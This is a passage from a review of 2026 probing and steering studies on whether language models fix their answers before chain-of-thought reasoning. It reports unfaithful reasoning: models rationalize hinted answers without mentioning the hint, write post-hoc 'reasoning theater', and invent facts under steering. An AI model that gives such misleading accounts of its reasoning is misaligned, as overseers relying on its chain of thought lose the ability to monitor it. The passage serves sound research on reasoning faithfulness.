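Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used these methods on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether everyday actions were socially acceptable, whether sentences contained anachronisms (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether statements about sports were plausible, and whether conclusions followed from short descriptions of, for example, the order of books on a shelf.

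Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the model's activity at the final colon. Cox and colleagues varied whether option A or option B meant "yes", so the probe could not succeed just by predicting a letter. They also took 50 correct responses per model and task, and either deleted the reasoning or replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

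| | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by deleting the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Before the models reasoned, their final answers were hardest to detect on the logic questions, where written reasoning helped most. Reasoning raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy on these questions from 65% to 90%, but it changed no model's accuracy on the social acceptability questions by more than three percentage points.

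Cox and colleagues treat the deletion results as evidence that the models had formed their answers before reasoning. The logic results suggest a different interpretation. Deleting the reasoning changed none of the logic answers from the two smallest Qwen models, although the probe's AUC for these models was only about 0.7. These models could answer without their reasoning, but they may have worked out each answer only in the forward pass that produced it, after the point where the probe was applied.

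Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering along the control direction for every model and task, most clearly in the largest Gemma and Qwen models. Some steered models made up facts to fit the new answer. One, given a question about the soccer player Lionel Messi, wrote that he is a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly but gave an answer that contradicted them. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

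Cox and colleagues argue that such well-chosen inventions show intact reasoning, so steering must have changed the answer rather than damaged the model. But they had a language model regrade a random sample of 200 steered responses, and in the original grading, 108 of those had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 47 were coherent inventions, and 40 had true premises and the wrong conclusion. Damage to the model's reasoning therefore probably explains some of the changed answers. They also steered every token the model wrote, including the answer. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the model directly towards a particular answer word, without altering anything that existed before the reasoning.

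They tested one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The AUC was considerably lower than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect beyond that of the control direction. They suggest that reasoning models work out most of the answer in the chain of thought.

### Decisions to use a tool

Two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, were easier to steer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested them on user requests accompanied by a list of software tools, and the models could call a tool or reply without one. Before the first word of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks.

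The probe became less accurate shortly after the reasoning began, then recovered to nearly perfect accuracy by the end. Its readings before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time. With only two options, unrelated readings could agree about half the time, so the reasoning may still change some decisions.

At the strongest settings, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the researchers pushed the model towards or away from using a tool. A control direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it wrote that the user must want to set the volume, and set it to 100. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered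 this model towards using tools on the same benchmark, 62 of 100 decisions changed. Two language models that judged the reasoning agreed on how to describe 58 of these changes, and in 53 of those they found that the model had invented facts or intentions to support its new decision.

The reasoning probably helped the steering change the model's decisions, even though these inventions look like post-hoc justification. In the same experiment, steering changed only 29 of 100 decisions when the model had no chain of thought. If the reasoning merely defended a decision already made, turning it off should have made little difference. The reasoning could have contributed because steering acted on every token, and each steered sentence became input for the next.

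Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which different parts of the network handle different tokens, and they thought it needed a different technique. Cox and colleagues' failure to steer the model may therefore be due more to their method than to how reasoning models work.

### Recall questions and hard science questions

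Both of those studies examined the model's internal activity before it began reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the whole chain of thought in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared results on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test that mostly requires recall, with those on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

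At each point in the reasoning, a probe predicted the model's final answer from its internal activity, and a second language model, the monitor, tried to tell from the text so far which answer the first had reached. Probes that used the activity at a single token failed, so the researchers used one that combines the activity of all the tokens so far. They also cut the reasoning short and asked the model for an answer, which gave results similar to the probe's.

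On the recall questions, the probe was accurate almost from the start, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On the science questions, both started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues calculated how fast each one's accuracy rose during the reasoning and took the difference. For DeepSeek-R1, this gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions, so on these harder questions its text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer formed. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.435 on recall and still 0.227 on science.

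In one recall question, about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the beginning. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. In another question, about Python, the model first favored the answer that was right for Python 2. Partway through, it wrote that the question concerned Python 3, and both the answer in its text and the probe's prediction changed.

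Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when a model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realization. On 215 of 522 recall questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's answer began at 90% or more and never fell below that. Moments of reconsideration, backtracking or realization made up 2.0% of the reasoning steps on these questions and 4.5% on the other recall questions, so they seem to reflect uncertainty about the question. But they did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's reading, so when a model writes "wait", its answer may not have changed at that moment. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider shortly after a change in the reading, whereas in GPT-OSS-120B these moments tended to come before one.

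The probe could also read the final answer earlier in larger models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe's accuracy started near chance even on the recall questions. If this trend continues, the answer is settled early for more questions in today's strongest models than in any model in these studies.

### Answers that settle partway through

An answer can also settle during the reasoning, well before the model stops writing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They kept only chains of thought that had clearly helped, leaving out questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. They asked the model for an answer after each sentence of its reasoning and found that confidence in the final answer usually jumped in a single sentence. Depending on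 the task, the jump came on average 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in Gemma and 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B.

Scalena and colleagues call everything after the jump "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same 61% of the time if the changes came before the jump and 95% if they came after it. When they changed half the numbers, it stayed the same 27% and 72% of the time, respectively. The later text could therefore still affect the answer if enough of its numbers were changed. None of these answers was pre-committed, since the model needed the earlier part of its reasoning to reach them.

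Boppana and colleagues emphasize how much a model's tendency to settle on an answer early depends on the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. The two findings are compatible because Scalena and colleagues had removed the questions that models could answer without reasoning, where one would most expect an early answer.

The difficulty of a problem also affects whether a model relies on its written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted mistakes into correct reasoning by Gemma 2 9B and had it continue. The model reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kinds of mistake differed between the tests, but that explains little of the pattern, since numerical mistakes alone led to wrong answers 64.5%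 of the time on difficult arithmetic. What counts as difficult depends on the model, so a stronger one might ignore its written steps on the same problems.

### Reading the influence of a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin combined probes with the hint tests of faithfulness. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as an expert's suggestion, and kept only the chains of thought that didn't mention it. A probe applied before the model began reasoning predicted whether the hint would change its answer, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. When the task was only to tell changed answers from those that had agreed with the hint anyway, this early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full chain of thought. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

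An AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 is well short of perfect prediction. The probe may also have detected the model's uncertainty about the question. Uncertainty makes a model more likely to follow a hint, but it doesn't mean the hinted answer is already set before the model reasons.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained another probe to identify which option the hint favored. In one test of Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The high accuracy at the start is unsurprising, because the hint was in the prompt. The hint may still have mattered during the dip, since a transformer can draw on earlier tokens. By the end, the probe could identify the hinted option even when the model had rejected it, so a probe can detect an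 option that isn't the model's answer.

### From a readable answer to idle reasoning

These results make it tempting to conclude that the reasoning is idle, in the sense that it contributes nothing to the answer. To get there from the success of a probe, one has to accept each of these steps:

1. A probe can predict the final answer before the model writes any reasoning.
2. It can do so because the model has already produced that answer internally.
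3. The model would give that answer whatever it went on to write.
4. Reasoning that could not have changed the answer contributes nothing.

The first step is well supported for some tasks, especially easy ones. The others are more doubtful.

A probe might predict the answer from features of the question, even if the model has not yet produced one. For example, one of Cox and colleagues' social questions asks whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate. A person who had never seen the model could guess its verdict from those words alone. To measure how well the wording alone predicts the answer, researchers can train a text-only baseline, a classifier that is given the words of the prompt but not the model's activity.

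*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used such a baseline. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak up, for instance because the group had accepted a wrong deadline. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the text-only baseline's 0.631. The probe was no better three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but its AUC reached 0.976 at the end. On this task, the decision seems to form late in the reasoning.

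The probe could easily detect an early decision when the model had made one. Mendi and Bent tested a version of the model they had trained to decide without reasoning, and there the probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt, against 0.621 for the text-only baseline. Its poor score at the start in the original model is therefore unlikely to mean that the probe didn't work.

The result comes from only 196 short excerpts, and in full conversations the early activity did predict the decision modestly better than the text. The reading at the end may also come partly from the reasoning itself, which may have stated the decision by then. In a separate test, though, Mendi and Bent replaced part or all of the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length and found that the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect on the decision.

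They also warn that a probe can learn to recognize where an example came from. In their data, the moments for speaking and for staying silent often came from different kinds of conversation, which made early decisions look easier to read than they were. One of Esakkiraja and colleagues' benchmarks may have the same problem, since it takes requests that a tool can handle from one collection and requests that no tool can handle from another.

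Cox and colleagues did not report a text-only baseline, but their probe must have done more than recognize the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers matched the dataset's labels on 86% of the social questions, so a probe that detected only the correct label would have had an AUC of about 0.86 (assuming balanced answers and errors). The actual AUC was 0.998, so the probe also predicted the answers that the dataset counts as wrong. It may still have been detecting whatever feature of the question led the model to its answer, such as an unpleasant word. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts like "implausible" rather than a message like "my answer is A".

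A model's internal activity can contain an answer without influencing what the model writes. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to nearly every question in a set of short logic problems, yet a probe could separate the problems whose correct answer was "yes" from the others, with an AUC of up to 1.00. At one layer, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.54 as the problems grew longer, so here too a probe can read less when the problems are harder.

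A probe used during the reasoning might also detect what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to predict the final answer from the same activity, was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance. When the researchers replaced this activity with the activity from just before the model named a different candidate, the model usually named that candidate instead, but its final answer almost never changed.

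This problem does not affect probes that look only at the prompt, and it is unlikely to explain all of Boppana and colleagues' results. When Han and colleagues used the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B with general-knowledge questions, they could read the model's final answer more easily than the next option it would mention. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it was detecting the model's answer rather than working out the correct one itself.

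**A leaning or a commitment.** Even if the model has already produced an answer, and that answer influences what it writes, it may be only a leaning. A juror who favors acquittal after the opening statements will probably vote that way, but the evidence can still change the verdict. An AUC measures how well a probe can sort questions by their eventual answers, not how firmly the model is committed to any one of them.

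Changing the reasoning is a better test of how settled an answer is. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, misleading reasoning overturned more than half of the answers on anachronisms, even though the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly. The models could have given them without reasoning, but they were leanings rather than settled answers. Misleading reasoning changed fewer of the verdicts on social acceptability, between 10% and 38%.

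A model may also keep its first answer because it checked the answer and found no error, so reasoning does nothing useful only if it fails to correct wrong first answers. On the Python question, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected a wrong first answer.

### Verdicts on moral questions

The most direct evidence that moral verdicts are fixed before reasoning comes from Cox and colleagues' social dataset, where the AUC was above 0.99 and deleting the reasoning changed at most 2% of answers. The questions concern everyday actions such as keeping things clean or telling on people, and many have an obvious answer. The models were small and had no special training in reasoning. Refusing a harmful request is a related kind of decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that in four reasoning models a probe could predict refusals before any thinking, with an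 AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, and that thinking rarely changed the outcome.

It is harder to tell when the answer forms in a real dilemma. It may not form during the reasoning, as it does for hard science questions, which take several steps that each depend on the last. The footbridge case is hard because two simple considerations conflict, and a model may not need any intermediate results to choose between them.

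Newer probe studies of moral judgment address related questions but do not test whether a reasoning model has settled its verdict on a dilemma before it reasons. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes could tell moral from neutral text in the first layer of the model OLMo 2. The model has done so little computation by that layer that the probes must rely mostly on the words, which is a good reason to include a baseline that uses only the text in any study of moral verdicts.

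Finer moral distinctions are harder to read from a model's internal activations. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tried to predict people's ratings of situations on ten moral categories, such as care and harm. The best probe explained only 26% of the variation in those ratings. A probe that easily predicts "acceptable" or "unacceptable" may therefore be detecting a general sense of approval and little of the specific considerations that go into a careful verdict.

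*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to following a moral judgment as it develops, using probes to detect which ethical framework Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were applying at each step of their reasoning. The probes' accuracy rose from 43% to 63% in Llama and to 67% in Qwen by the fourth step. The framework may have become more settled as the models reasoned, or easier to detect because they had written more about it.

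Behavioral experiments give some evidence that moral reasoning can change what a model does. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), models had an incentive to act against their own moral judgment. Before choosing, they either reasoned about what was at stake or did a non-moral task. After the moral reasoning, Llama-3.1 chose the action it judged wrong about 30% as often as after the other task, and OLMo-3 about 72% as often. Extra tokens alone cannot explain the difference, since both tasks were the same length. On OLMo-3, though, just naming the moral rule produced about a third of the effect.

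*Think Before You Lie* (2026) measures a model's moral leaning without a probe. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced, and the model chooses whether to correct the manager or accept the praise. The researchers recorded the probability of each choice immediately after the dilemma, and again after the model had deliberated for a set number of sentences, from one to 64. They concluded that reasoning makes models more honest, which implies that the first leaning does not always determine the final choice.

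Madur found that thinking changed at most 9% of verdicts in larger and newer models. The models may have settled on a verdict before reasoning and then defended it, or they may have reasoned afresh and usually reached the same conclusion. To tell these apart, researchers could probe for the verdict before the model reasons, compare the result with a text-only baseline, and then replace the reasoning with a good argument for the other side. If the model had already settled on its verdict, it should keep that verdict despite the argument.
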